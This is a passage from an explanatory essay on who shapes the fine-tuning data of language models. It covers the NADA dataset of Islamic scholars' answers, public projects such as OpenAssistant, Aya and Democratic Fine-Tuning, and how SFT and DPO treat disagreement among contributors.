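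Sencar and colleagues give no sample question or answer, but a variation on the blood pressure question can illustrate what the framework requires. Suppose a patient writes, "My tablets make me dizzy when I fast. Can I stop taking them for Ramadan?" The patient assumes that fasting must take priority over the tablets. A good answer would explain the medical danger of stopping them, but also address the religious question of whether the patient has to fast at all, and point out that the tablets could take priority because the Qur'an excuses the sick. If a model replied only "ask your doctor", it would say nothing false but would leave the religious question unanswered.

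### Finding the questions that models get wrong

The experts took questions from their own fields, from public debates, and from what people kept asking in classrooms and community settings. They entered each question into a purpose-built platform, which displayed answers from three models side by side in random order. One was a leading commercial model, and the other two ran locally, including the one the team planned to improve. The researchers had considered showing more models, but reading so many long answers put too much strain on the experts.

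An expert marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and the rule was to keep a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. Sometimes the experts started from a distinction they cared about, such as between scholarly consensus and legitimate disagreement, and then looked for a question wording that would show whether a model's answers reflected it.

This procedure directs scarce expert time to the questions where models fail. The resulting questions are not a sample of what users ask, and Sencar and colleagues did not intend them to be. Theological and religious issues account for 42.1% of the questions, political and social issues for 16.1%, and bioethics and medicine for 10.4%. The rule also admitted questions that the model due for training had answered well, because a failure by any of the three models was enough. The experts did not apply the rule strictly, and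 for 303 of the 2,546 questions they supplied an alternative answer without marking any model's answer as unacceptable.

### Writing, reviewing and discarding

For each remaining question, an expert could write an answer from scratch, edit one of the models' answers, or adapt material from an outside source. Editing made sense when a draft had a sound structure, but the experts usually started again if it lacked an essential distinction or its reasoning was poor. They considered an answer's other qualities only if it was factually correct.

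Members of each team reviewed one another's answers, and the team leads periodically commented on the other teams' work. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model also scored every answer for general qualities such as clarity and completeness, and the leads rechecked those with low scores. These scores did not test the framework. The model gave its top score to 92.2% of Team 1's answers, 22.2% of Team 2's and 11.7% of Team 3's.

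Reviewers dropped the small number of questions whose right answer they could not agree on, typically ones with several plausible interpretations. This made the dataset more consistent, but it also removed the cases on which the scholars disagreed most, even though they wanted the model to handle disagreement well.

Language models then corrected grammar and formatting and translated the examples so that each existed in Arabic and English. Because a small error in scripture can be serious, another tool looked for quotations from the Qur'an and the hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) and replaced them with verified text. Team members checked 50 translations from each team's share.

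Of the 2,782 finished answers, 543 (19.5%) are unedited language model output. Nearly all of these came from Team 2, which took 47.3% of its answers directly from models, compared with 0.2% for Team 1 and 9.5% for Team 3. Models may have contributed more than this, because the answers counted as human-written may include model answers that an expert lightly edited.

An expert approved all of these answers, so they still reflect expert judgment. But an expert who approves a ready-made answer is again acting as a preference annotator, judging answers instead of writing them.

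Producing the preference data required almost no extra work from the experts. Whenever an expert had rejected a model's answer, the researchers paired that answer with the expert's own answer to the same question, or with another model's answer that the expert had accepted. The platform's logs yielded 5,386 preference pairs from 2,243 questions. Sencar and colleagues class the preferred answer as expert-written in 91% of the pairs.

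### Answers that give their reasons

NADA's experts tried to explain each conclusion as well as state it, so that a reader could follow the reasoning. Some evidence suggests that explanations help the model too. In *Beyond Labels* (Kabir, Sultan and colleagues, 2024), 12 annotators, mostly without special training in ethics, labeled 5,000 short statements as ethical or unethical and wrote down why. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the labels alone and on the labels with the reasons. Llama-2 correctly classified 62.8% of 500 statements held back for testing after training on labels alone, and 89.4% after training on labels and reasons. A panel of five evaluators rated 38.4% of its explanations as bad in the first case and 9.4% in the second.

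The comparison probably overstates the benefit of training on reasons. The other model, Mistral, scored only 47.4% after training on labels, less than if it had called every statement ethical, since 57.7% of the statements carry that label. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 78.6% with labels alone. Llama-2's advantage shrinks from about 27 percentage points to 11 when it is compared with BERT.

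Later work suggests the same. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes supervised training on ethically ambiguous situations and concludes that examples work better when they show the model's good reasoning for its behaviour than when they show the behaviour alone. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage in small-scale tests with 4-billion-parameter models, including a test of whether a model mentions animal welfare where it is relevant. NADA cannot add to this evidence because Sencar and colleagues did not train a version on the same answers without the explanations.

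### What the examples changed

To test the effect of NADA's data, Sencar and colleagues added them to the training process described in *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an account of Qatar's national Arabic–English AI platform. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that had received further pre-training on Arabic and English text. With NADA included, the SFT corpus held about 2.94 million examples, of which roughly one in a thousand came from the experts.

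The researchers trained three versions. The baseline went through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), both on the general data only. The SFT version added NADA's demonstrations to the first stage and kept the second stage the same. The SFT+DPO version also added NADA's preference pairs to the second stage. Comparing the three therefore isolates what each part of NADA contributed beyond ordinary post-training.

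After the dataset was complete, each of the three team leads wrote 50 new test questions. The leads then compared the models' answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written each answer. They could prefer one answer, declare a tie between two good ones, or fail both. Their instructions put factual correctness first and consistency with the framework second. The table gives the share of judgments in favour of each model; ties and double failures make up the rest.

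| Author of the test questions | SFT version v. baseline | SFT+DPO version v. baseline | SFT+DPO version v. SFT version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's lead | 80.0% v. 6.7% | 70.7% v. 7.3% | 30.7% v. 30.0% |
| Team 2's lead | 33.3% v. 20.7% | 29.5% v. 16.1% | 26.7% v. 19.3% |
| Team 3's lead | 40.7% v. 16.0% | 36.9% v. 14.8% | 26.7% v. 13.3% |
| All questions | 51.3% v. 14.4% | 45.8% v. 12.7% | 28.0% v. 20.9% |

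The demonstrations made a clear difference overall, but its size varied between the teams' questions. Team 1's questions made up a third of the test but accounted for about two-thirds of the SFT version's advantage. On the other 100 questions, the leads preferred the SFT version in 37% of judgments and the baseline in 18%. On Team 2's questions alone, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .076).

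The benefit of the preference pairs is uncertain. If the SFT and SFT+DPO versions were equally good, an advantage at least as large as the one observed for SFT+DPO would occur by chance about one time in six (p = .166). The team leads called more than a third of these comparisons a tie. There are also signs that the extra pairs made some answers worse. When Team 3's lead compared the baseline with the SFT+DPO version, they failed both answers on some questions. On 62.5% of those questions, they had preferred the SFT version to the baseline. The benefit may be small because the pairs added little new material. They used questions that were already in the SFT data, and most of the preferred answers were probably there too.

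Training on NADA barely changed the model's general abilities. On the English version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the baseline scored 56.34%, the SFT version 56.02% and the SFT+DPO version 56.12%. The SFT version's largest losses were about 1.3 points, on tests of Arabic grammar and Arab cultural values. Its score on a test of Islamic knowledge hardly changed, from 74.21% to 74.01%, which suggests that the model learned a way of answering rather than many new facts.

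Sencar and colleagues also describe ways in which answers continued to fail, but don't say which version was responsible. Some answers left out a distinction that the question depended on. Others expressed certainty where scholars disagree, or cited disagreement to avoid a clear answer that the framework supported. A few introduced Islam when the question hadn't mentioned it, or were written in the first person as a believer.

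### How far to trust the judgments

The three team leads who assessed the models had also shaped the framework, supervised the dataset and written the test questions, so they were grading their own work. The researchers therefore checked whether each lead favoured the NADA-trained models more on questions from their own team. Team 1's lead chose a NADA-trained model in 50.0% of judgments on Team 1's questions and 20.7% on the others, while the other two leads chose these models less often on their own teams' questions. On Team 1's questions, the leads of Teams 2 and 3 preferred the SFT version to the baseline 94% and 82% of the time, compared with 64% for Team 1's own lead. The SFT version's high scores on those questions must therefore come from something about the questions themselves, not from a generous lead.

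The check cannot detect a bias that all three leads share. They may have liked the trained models' answers because they resembled what the leads had spent a year writing. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection against this, since the SFT version's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152. The leads were more likely to prefer a NADA-trained model the longer its answer was relative to the baseline's. Sencar and colleagues point out that the framework calls for context and explanation, which take space, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate this from a preference for long answers. Also testing the baseline with instructions to write longer answers would have helped to separate the two.

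Agreement among the leads was also low, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.142 across all comparisons. Kappa was 0.183 when they compared the SFT version with the baseline and 0.036, hardly better than chance, when they compared the two NADA-trained versions. The leads disagreed partly because they had different standards for an adequate answer. In the comparison of the SFT version with the baseline, Team 1's lead judged both answers inadequate 32.0% of the time, while the other two leads did so 6.0% and 5.3% of the time.

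By Coyne's reasoning, the low kappa is a problem here because the three leads were applying a standard they had helped to write. Some disagreement is expected, since the framework allows more than one good answer and the leads were told not to penalise legitimate alternatives. All three still preferred the SFT version to the baseline overall, by 35.3% to 7.3%, 58.0% to 14.0% and 60.7% to 22.0%. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the demonstrations moved the model in the direction the scholars wanted, but it gives little reason to trust the verdict on any single answer.

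### Who chose the values?

PALMS and NADA used a similar chain of steps, but they gave the decisions to different people.

| Decision | PALMS | NADA |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two researchers at OpenAI | Senior scholars of Islam |
| Training questions | The same researchers | Scholars in all three teams |
| Answers | A professional writer, with outlines for ten of them | The scholars, who took 19.5% verbatim from models |
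| Test questions | The researchers | The three team leads |
| Grading | Hired raters, who followed the researchers' positions | The three team leads |

Solaiman and Dennison took their positions from US law and international human rights law, which they describe as "the lens the authors felt able to model". OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) adds Western movements for equality, such as the American civil rights movement, as a source. The raters came from outside the company, which makes their scores more independent than those of NADA's leads. But they judged only whether an answer matched the positions, not whether the positions were right. In Coyne's terms, both the raters and the professional writer extended the researchers' judgment.

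Solaiman and Dennison did not claim that their values were universal. They wrote that members of a community must inform any stance that affects it. OpenAI listed whom to consult as one of its unanswered questions. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflicts in GPT-3, welcomed the human involvement in PALMS but noted that the method makes it critical to consider the values and lived experience of its engineers, writers and evaluators.

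NADA's scholars had much more power than the contractors for PALMS or InstructGPT. They set the principles, chose the questions, wrote or approved the answers and judged the results. Within their own tradition, they come close to Mintz-Woo's weak moral experts, and they are an obvious choice for questions about what it teaches. But their expertise does not settle whether a model should answer from within that tradition.

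Sencar and colleagues say that the dataset does not represent what Muslims believe, and that a different group of experts could have judged some questions differently. Three of the paper's nine authors also belong to the team behind Fanar, so the project was not wholly independent of a developer. Sencar and colleagues describe no role for ordinary Muslims in writing the framework or judging the answers. Ordinary Muslims had at most an indirect influence, through the questions that the experts had heard in classrooms and community settings.

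## How can communities and the public shape the training data?

A developer who wants to involve a wider public than NADA did can ask people for examples or for the criteria that examples must meet. Suppose fifty patients meet to improve a model's answer to the question about blood pressure tablets. They could write fifty answers, which would put their own words into the SFT data but wouldn't state what the model should learn from them. Or they could agree that a good answer must deal with the cost of a replacement. That would make the aim explicit, but someone else would have to write the answers and decide whether the same rule applies to a question about asthma inhalers.

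### Volunteers who write demonstrations

OpenAssistant, organised by the German non-profit LAION, was an early attempt to have the public write the examples. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages by more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Other volunteers ranked competing replies and checked messages for spam and quality, contributing 461,292 quality ratings, nearly three per message. The replies could be used as demonstrations for SFT and the rankings for preference training.

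Anyone with an internet connection could join, but the people who did were much alike. Of the 226 who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. Most messages were in English or Spanish, and the most active volunteers disproportionately influenced the data. In Coyne's terms, the group was neither representative nor chosen for its diversity. Recruiting this way would probably attract few people who have taken blood pressure tablets for twenty years.

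The organisers trained chat models on the conversations and published the data under an open licence. Researchers at the University of Washington soon used part of the data to train another family of models, Guanaco. An open licence lets others keep using volunteers' work after the project ends, but the volunteers have no say in which models are trained on it.

Aya, a project of the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, recruited people for the languages they spoke. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 contributors from 119 countries produced about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages. Fluent speakers wrote new examples, edited existing ones and rated one another's work. Peer review was essential because no development team can read 65 languages. But it requires at least two active speakers of each language, and in some languages a handful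 of people wrote most of the examples.

Cohere's researchers combined the dataset with much larger amounts of translated and template-based material to train Aya 101, a model for 101 languages. At least 36 of those languages had no demonstrations from Aya's volunteers. Aya greatly widened the range of people who wrote examples, but the organisers still designed the tasks and decided how much weight to give the volunteers' writing in training.

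### Stories about gender

A much smaller project asked participants to correct gender bias. In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Dal Molin and Rowe had 65 participants curate a dataset, then used it to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Another 19 participants then evaluated the fine-tuned model by interacting with it.

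Dal Molin and Rowe propose that fine-tuning can be an act of "repair" if it rests on care, consent and agency. They draw on care ethics, which judges conduct by how well it responds to other people's needs, and on "situated knowledges", an idea closely related to standpoint epistemology. On this view, the people a model misrepresents help to repair it, and their experience is a reason to involve them.

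Their dataset appears to be CoDIGIT, which Dal Molin describes in *Emerging realities and imaginaries in a participatory fine-tuning dataset*. Her count of 84 participants matches the sum of 65 and 19. The dataset contains 105 prompts with answers, all written by participants. The answers are short stories that show what participants think an aligned model should write about gender.

Stories can convey things that are hard to put in a rule. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) distinguishes several ways a model can harm groups outside its developers' focus, including demeaning them, reducing them to a rigid stereotype, and erasing them. A rule against slurs addresses only the first. A story about a tired surgeon catching a late train, who is a transgender woman, can avoid all three without mentioning them. Participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different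 gender identities see language models, also suggested that real testimonies and varied life stories would improve representation.

The drawback is that nothing in a story marks which of its features matter. The SFT loss applies equally to every token, so the surgeon's train counts as much as her gender. If most of the stories have working women as their main characters, the model might learn to write about working women, or it might just learn to write short stories. A larger and more varied set would make the intended pattern clearer, and participants could help by writing two versions of a story that differ only in the feature they care about.

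Participants can also ask for too little. Dal Molin observes that the stories reflect both what their writers wanted from a language model and what they imagined it could produce. So even people who are free to write any answer may hold back because of what they have seen models do. A facilitator could reduce this problem by asking for the best possible story before showing anyone the model's attempt.

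Dal Molin used the opposite order in the Scottish AI Summit's public workshop *Bias in Generative AI*. Groups first discussed their identities and wrote prompts for an open-source model. They then judged how biased its outputs were, looked for recurring themes and devised alternatives that reflected their values. Like NADA's platform, this approach starts from real failures, but participants may base their alternatives on the model's plots and characters.

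Using separate evaluators avoided NADA's problem of people grading their own work. But 19 people may not agree on what counts as bias. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* found that some participants considered a response stereotypical or offensive while others considered it neutral or appropriate, and that these perceptions varied with gender identity. The results could therefore depend on who is in the evaluation group.

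Dal Molin and Rowe's published abstract presents the work as a proof of concept. It does not report what the 19 evaluators concluded, or whether the fine-tuned model was less biased than the original. The project shows that members of the public can write an SFT dataset and that others can test the resulting model, but it isn't yet evidence that the public's stories reduced bias.

### Criteria from a community's own discussion

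Developers usually begin with general qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or toxicity, and ask annotators to score answers on each. *CALMA* (2025), short for "context-aligned axes for language model alignment", instead begins with an open-ended discussion of how a particular community would use a model. The researchers then derive the axes, or qualities to measure, from the concerns that come up.

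For the tablets, a patients' group might start by describing advice that members had received and could not use. One person could not afford the new prescription, another could not get an appointment for six weeks, and a third had no way to check her blood pressure at home. A researcher might combine these complaints into an axis called "can the patient act on this?" An accurate, polite and harmless answer could then get a low score if the patient could not act on it.

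A pilot with two communities found priorities that standard tests did not cover. This supports asking people before choosing the measures, although two communities can't show how often standard measures miss something important. The axes also depend on the researcher's interpretation. "Can the patient act on this?" could equally have been three axes, for money, waiting times and equipment, and a model might do well on the combined axis while ignoring the cost. The group should therefore review and correct the axes before anyone uses them to write or select demonstrations.

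### Values cards and the moral graph

In Democratic Fine-Tuning, participants give the values behind an answer and their views on how those values relate. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the method with a grant from OpenAI. Its plan, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, argues that a short list of principles, as in Constitutional AI, can't cover the enormous range of personal, medical and workplace situations in which people will use language models, and that a model can interpret a word such as "helpful" in ways nobody can inspect. The institute wanted something closer to case law, in which many specific judgments accumulate and anyone can look up the ones behind a given answer.

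Participants begin with a contentious prompt and tell a chatbot what a model should consider when it responds. Imagine that Alice reads the question about the tablets and says, "It should tell her not to stop." The chatbot asks why this matters to her, and Alice explains that people often don't know the danger until it is too late. The chatbot then drafts a values card, a short description of the consideration behind her answer:

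> **Informed about danger.** Make sure the person understands what could happen if they stop the tablets suddenly.

Alice can continue the conversation until she is satisfied with the card. If the database already has a card that would lead to the same choices, the system uses that card instead. In the next stage, she sees other people's cards and selects those that would be wise to consider for this prompt.

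The final stage links the cards. Suppose Betty's card reads, "Explain the danger, find out what makes the tablets hard to take, and help the person raise it with their doctor." The system asks Alice whether Betty's card is more comprehensive than her own, meaning that a model that considered Betty's card would no longer need to consider Alice's. Alice agrees, because Betty's card includes the warning. Her judgment becomes a link from her card to Betty's, but only for this prompt.

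The moral graph is the collection of all such votes and links. A vote is a triple $(u, p, c)$, meaning that participant *u* thinks consideration *c* applies to prompt *p*. A link is $(u, p, c_0, c_1)$, meaning that *u* thinks $c_1$ is more comprehensive than $c_0$ for that prompt. Because the graph records who made each judgment, an auditor could trace a value back to the people who supported it.

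Someone still has to decide how to count support for each card. Suppose ten people take part. Six have Alice's card, three have Betty's, and Carla has her own. Carla's card adds to Betty's by saying that the model should support a patient who understands the danger and still decides to stop. Five of the six people with Alice's card consider Betty's more comprehensive, and all three with Betty's card say the same of Carla's. If each person counts as a supporter of their own card and of any card they judged more comprehensive, Alice's card has six supporters, Betty's eight and Carla's four.

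The post also suggests a more aggressive rule. Since Alice trusts Betty's judgment on this matter, and Betty prefers Carla's card, the system could count Alice as a supporter of Carla's card too. Carla's card would then have nine supporters and win, although five of them never compared it with anything. A setting called *h* determines how far the count follows such chains.

This rule lets one person's good idea win even if most people hadn't thought of it. But Alice wanted the model to tell the patient not to stop, and she might reject a card that supports a patient who stops anyway. Endorsing one of Betty's values doesn't commit her to all of Betty's later choices. She may also not know that her vote now counts towards Carla's card. The post acknowledges a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy. The hope is to find a setting that produces a wiser model than most users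 would vote for while keeping it grounded in their contributions. If the developer chooses *h*, it also chooses how to make that trade-off. It would be safer to ask Alice about Carla's card before counting her vote for it.

To train a model on the graph, the system would first find the parts that deal with situations morally similar to a new prompt. It would then apply the counting rule to select the wisest considerations, and estimate how well an answer put them into practice. The resulting scores would be used to train a reward model, so the plan is closer to RLHF than to SFT. A developer could also use the graph for SFT by giving the winning card to the people or models that write the demonstrations.

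Language models therefore do a good deal of the interpretation in this method. They write the cards, help decide which cards are duplicates, propose links and may judge which situations are similar. Participants approve their own cards, which guards against errors at the start, but they do not approve the comparison between, say, blood pressure tablets and antidepressants. A patient group might think those cases differ in the way that matters.

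The interview is also designed to remove some kinds of disagreement. If a participant gives "white supremacy" as a value, the chatbot looks for a motive that others could relate to, such as protecting one's community, and the participant must agree that it captures what they meant. This can uncover common ground, but it can also leave out of the record a conflict that still exists. According to the post, the method should not settle questions on which one group must lose for another to win. One such question could be whether a model should help patients obtain a scarce drug ahead of others.

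In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman reported a trial in which a representative sample of 500 Americans considered three deliberately divisive prompts, including one asking for advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had designated the women as experts.

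That last result is encouraging because it suggests that lived experience can gain influence without a developer giving it extra votes. However, the researchers did not train a model on the graph. People's approval of the graph is weak evidence of how they would judge a model's answers, especially since each answer would depend on several further interpretations they had not seen.

### Testing a policy while drafting it

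Feng (2025) argues in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* that many efforts to collect public input are one-way, so participants cannot confirm whether their contributions have the effects they intended. He proposes that participants draft a policy together in short cycles, testing and revising it as a designer would a rough prototype. His proposal draws on a policymaking initiative at an AI company.

*PolicyPad* (2025), by Feng, Kuo and colleagues, presents a shared editor in which several people can write a policy while each of them tests how a model responds under the current draft. The researchers built it after observing 9 experts in 19 policymaking workshops over 15 weeks.

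Suppose a group writes the rule "Never tell a patient to stop taking prescribed medicine." One member tests it by describing a patient who took a blood pressure tablet an hour ago and whose lips and tongue are now swelling. The model follows the rule and advises against any change before the next appointment. Some blood pressure tablets can cause this dangerous swelling, so the group adds an exception for emergencies and tests the rule again. Without the test, the mistake might have gone into hundreds of demonstrations before anyone noticed.

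Feng, Kuo and colleagues evaluated the tool with 22 experts in mental health and law, who worked in eight groups. They found that it improved collaboration, gave participants rapid feedback and led to new ideas for policies. The tool therefore seems useful for finding gaps in a normative framework. But the model in such a test follows a policy it has just been given, with no SFT between drafts. A model trained on demonstrations of the same policy might apply it too broadly or miss the exception, so the participants would need to test the model again after training.

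### What editors know but can't easily write down

Encyclopedia editors normally check a text before publication, but they cannot check a chatbot's answers before readers see them, so they have a practical reason to agree on criteria in advance. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) studied how editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia could set the standards for such a system. They report that Store Norske Leksikon, a Norwegian encyclopedia, experimented with its own chatbot but decided not to launch it because current models "hallucinate too much".

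Before the workshops, the project had decided that the chatbot would base its answers on the encyclopedia's articles, decline questions outside the encyclopedia's scope, and give the most relevant material rather than everything available. The editors later worked within these limits on a standard for the character and quality of the answers.

Four senior editors attended the first workshop in late 2025, with a project manager and a researcher. All four helped to train new editors, so they were used to explaining the encyclopedia's approach. Their main concern was that some articles were outdated or contradicted one another, and that the chatbot might present an old article as reliable knowledge. The group called for the system to filter sources or weight them by quality and date. Better demonstrations would do little to solve this, since a model can faithfully summarise an outdated article.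 If the project had asked the editors only for SFT examples, it could have missed this concern.

The editors also disliked the tone of the prototype chatbot, which copied the formal style of the articles. The encyclopedia had once served academically trained professionals but now aimed to be "for everyone", with many young users. The editors had a clear sense of what would suit these readers but could not yet express it in a form that developers could build into the system.

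Enni and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge, like that of the peer specialists. When asked directly for their rules, editors tend to give official policy or a later rationalisation. Researchers are more likely to learn the actual standard by watching editors correct a text.

The second workshop, in spring 2026, therefore gave four senior editors, three of whom had attended the first, answers by a language model to annotate and revise before the meeting. The group then discussed the changes and the reasons for them, and developed an "editorial standard" through several drafts. This is a list of principles for the chatbot's answers, which the editors are meant to revise as the system and their own practice change. It has to make sense both to editors, who judge whether it describes their work accurately, and to developers, who have to implement it.

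Supervised fine-tuning is only one way to implement such a standard. Enni and colleagues also mention changing the text that the model receives with each question and adding software that filters its answers. The workshop is also useful for an SFT project because a reader's question paired with an answer that an editor has corrected is already a demonstration. The written principle explains why the editor made the change, which other writers could not reliably infer from the corrected answer.

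The study is better evidence for the method of eliciting standards than for the quality of the resulting chatbot. It involved five editors at one institution, all senior enough to speak for its existing practice. The workshops did not include the young readers whose needs had prompted the change of tone. The editors acted as proxies for them, as teachers did for children in some projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Asking a few pupils to mark the sentences they didn't understand would have been a simple check.

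### What participants control, and what others must interpret

The projects differ more in how much of the process, from contribution to trained model, participants could see and change than in how many people took part.

| Project | What participants controlled | What others still had to decide | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Prompts, answers and ratings | Guidelines and the way to combine ratings | SFT and preference training |
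| Aya | Prompts and answers in their own languages | Tasks and the mix with other data | SFT |
| Dal Molin and Rowe | Stories, and judgments of the trained model | Whether and how to act on those judgments | Fine-tuning on written answers |
| CALMA | The concerns behind each axis | How to define and measure the axes | Pilot of the axes |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Values cards, votes and links | The counting rule, similar cases and quality of answers | Planned through a reward model |
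| PolicyPad | Policy text and test cases | How to turn the policy into training data | None during drafting |
| Enni and colleagues | Principles for the chatbot's answers | How to implement the principles | SFT is one of several options |

Examples written by participants need the least interpretation before training, because the model is trained on the participants' own words. It is uncertain, though, how the model will answer questions that no example covers. If patients write only about blood pressure tablets, neither they nor the developer has decided how the model should answer someone who wants to stop taking antidepressants.

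Criteria can cover both medicines, but more people interpret each criterion before it affects a model. "Respect the patient's choice" could lead one writer to list the risks neutrally and another to help the patient plan how to stop. The principles in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which members of the public proposed and voted on, leave similar room for interpretation. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* notes that Anthropic has acknowledged its developers' "outsized role" in choosing its models' principles. Public votes can reduce that role, but whoever applies the principles still has some influence over the model's answers.

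Enni and colleagues usefully distinguish participants who are only a source of data from those who can examine, contest and revise what others make of their contributions. OpenAssistant's volunteers could review one another's messages, but they did not have similar control over every model that later used those messages. An editor who can have the standard for answers reconsidered after seeing a bad one has more influence than these volunteers, even if she never writes a demonstration.

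In a project that can hold several meetings, participants could do both kinds of work. The patients would first correct some of the model's answers about tablets, then discuss their corrections and write down the principles behind them. Other writers could use those principles to write demonstrations about antidepressants, insulin and inhalers. The patients would check a sample of the demonstrations before training and question the model afterwards. If the model now helped people stop insulin as readily as it discussed a change of blood pressure tablet, the patients could correct the principle as well as the answer.

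## What should be done when contributors disagree?

Suppose 100 contributors each write an answer to the question about the blood pressure tablets. Seventy tell the patient not to stop before speaking to a doctor (answer A). The other thirty explain the danger and leave the decision to the patient (answer B). Everyone has the facts right, so a pharmacist's review won't resolve the disagreement. If the team puts all 100 demonstrations into the training data, the loss function determines how much each view counts.

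### What SFT does with conflicting answers

To keep the calculation short, treat A and B as two fixed texts, and let *q* be the probability that the model gives to A. The SFT loss on the 100 demonstrations is then

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -70\log q - 30\log(1-q)$$

The slope of the loss is −70/*q* + 30/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability the model gives A. This is zero when 70(1 − *q*) = 30*q*, or *q* = 0.7. The loss is 61.1 at that point. It rises to 69.3 if the model treats the answers as equally likely, and to 138.9 if the model gives A a probability of 0.99, because each of the thirty B demonstrations then adds a large penalty. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that this kind of loss pushes a model towards the distribution of its training population.

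SFT therefore keeps the minority view in the model, but users may never see it. If the system samples in proportion to the probabilities, about 30 patients in 100 get answer B. Developers can make the system favour likelier tokens by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, B's share falls to about 16%. At zero, the system always picks the likeliest next token, so every patient gets A.

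Real contributors also word the same view differently, so a model can end up following the most common wording instead of the most common view. Suppose 25 of the A answers begin "Do not", 25 begin "It is" and 20 begin "Please", while all 30 B answers begin "You can". "You" is now the most likely first word, so at a temperature of zero every patient gets the minority's answer.

The 70–30 result also assumes that the model fits these 100 demonstrations perfectly and learns from nothing else. If it also trains on thousands of examples where the response refers patients to a doctor, B's share will probably be below 30%.

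Preference training treats the same split differently. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers and 70 prefer A. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(β[*h*(A) − *h*(B)]) equals 0.7, so *h*(A) − *h*(B) is about 0.85/β. With β at 0.1, a common setting, and a reference model that found both answers equally likely, the trained model would make A about 4,800 times as likely as B, even though 30 of the 100 annotators preferred B. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment training makes models' answers less representative of the spread of opinion in a population.

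### Five ways to handle the split

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model can be pluralistic. A *distributionally* pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. An *Overton* pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together; the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A *steerably* pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective when asked. An SFT team can choose to aim for any of these.

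| Remedy | What patients see | Form of pluralism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Always A | None | Thirty contributors have no influence |
| Keep all answers | A or B, by chance | Distributional | Patients with the same question get different advice |
| One answer that reports the disagreement | Both views | Overton | A weak view can look as strong as a good one |
| Labels that select a view | A or B, by choice | Steerable | Somebody has to choose the labels and the default |
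| Separate models | The view of the model they use | Steerable, or Overton if a system combines them | Each model learns from less data |

A majority vote gives consistent advice and suits questions of fact, where Coyne's argument from Condorcet applies. On questions of value, it can exclude the same people every time. If the same thirty contributors lose on every prompt, the training data will include nothing they wrote, even though they did 30% of the writing.

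Keeping all the answers is the natural route to distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the aim as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *P_M* is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, and *P_H* is how often people in the reference group *g* give it. The paper stresses that *P_H* is itself an estimate. Even if the 100 contributors were a random sample of patients, thirty B answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 39%. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form for jobs such as simulating a population or trying out a survey. They warn that it repeats common opinions even when those are harmful, and that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Medical advice is surely such a case.

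For an Overton answer, the team has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest surveying people, grouping the answers by meaning, and then polling again or setting a minimum level of support. A writer could then merge A and B into one demonstration that explains the danger and says that most contributors would want the patient to see a doctor first, while others would leave the choice to an informed patient.

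Merging contributors' views into one text risks false balance. If 5% of contributors recommended garlic instead of tablets, a threshold of 3% would include garlic, so the pharmacists need to remove factual errors before anyone counts support. It also helps to state how much support each view has, as NADA's scholars wanted, although Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models were poor at this. Another approach is to train for several perspectives directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model. In an SFT project, none of the 100 contributors wrote the merged text, so people from both sides should check that it describes their view fairly.

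The team can add a label to each prompt, such as "this patient wants a clear recommendation" or "this patient wants to decide for themselves", so that the A and B demonstrations no longer give conflicting answers to the same input. The loss is then lowest when the model always gives A with the first label and B with the second. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* cautions that a change in the output isn't enough to show that this has worked. A model that adds "it's up to you" and then repeats answer A has responded to the label without representing the view.

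Labels for groups are less precise than labels for views. Contributors over 65 also disagree with one another, so the label "over 65" would again mix conflicting views, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can flatten a group into a stereotype. Group labels can still be useful for differences between countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) trained models on data that reflected national differences in a values survey, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their countries' values. But many patients will never choose a label, so the developer must pick a default for them and still decide how to handle the disagreement.

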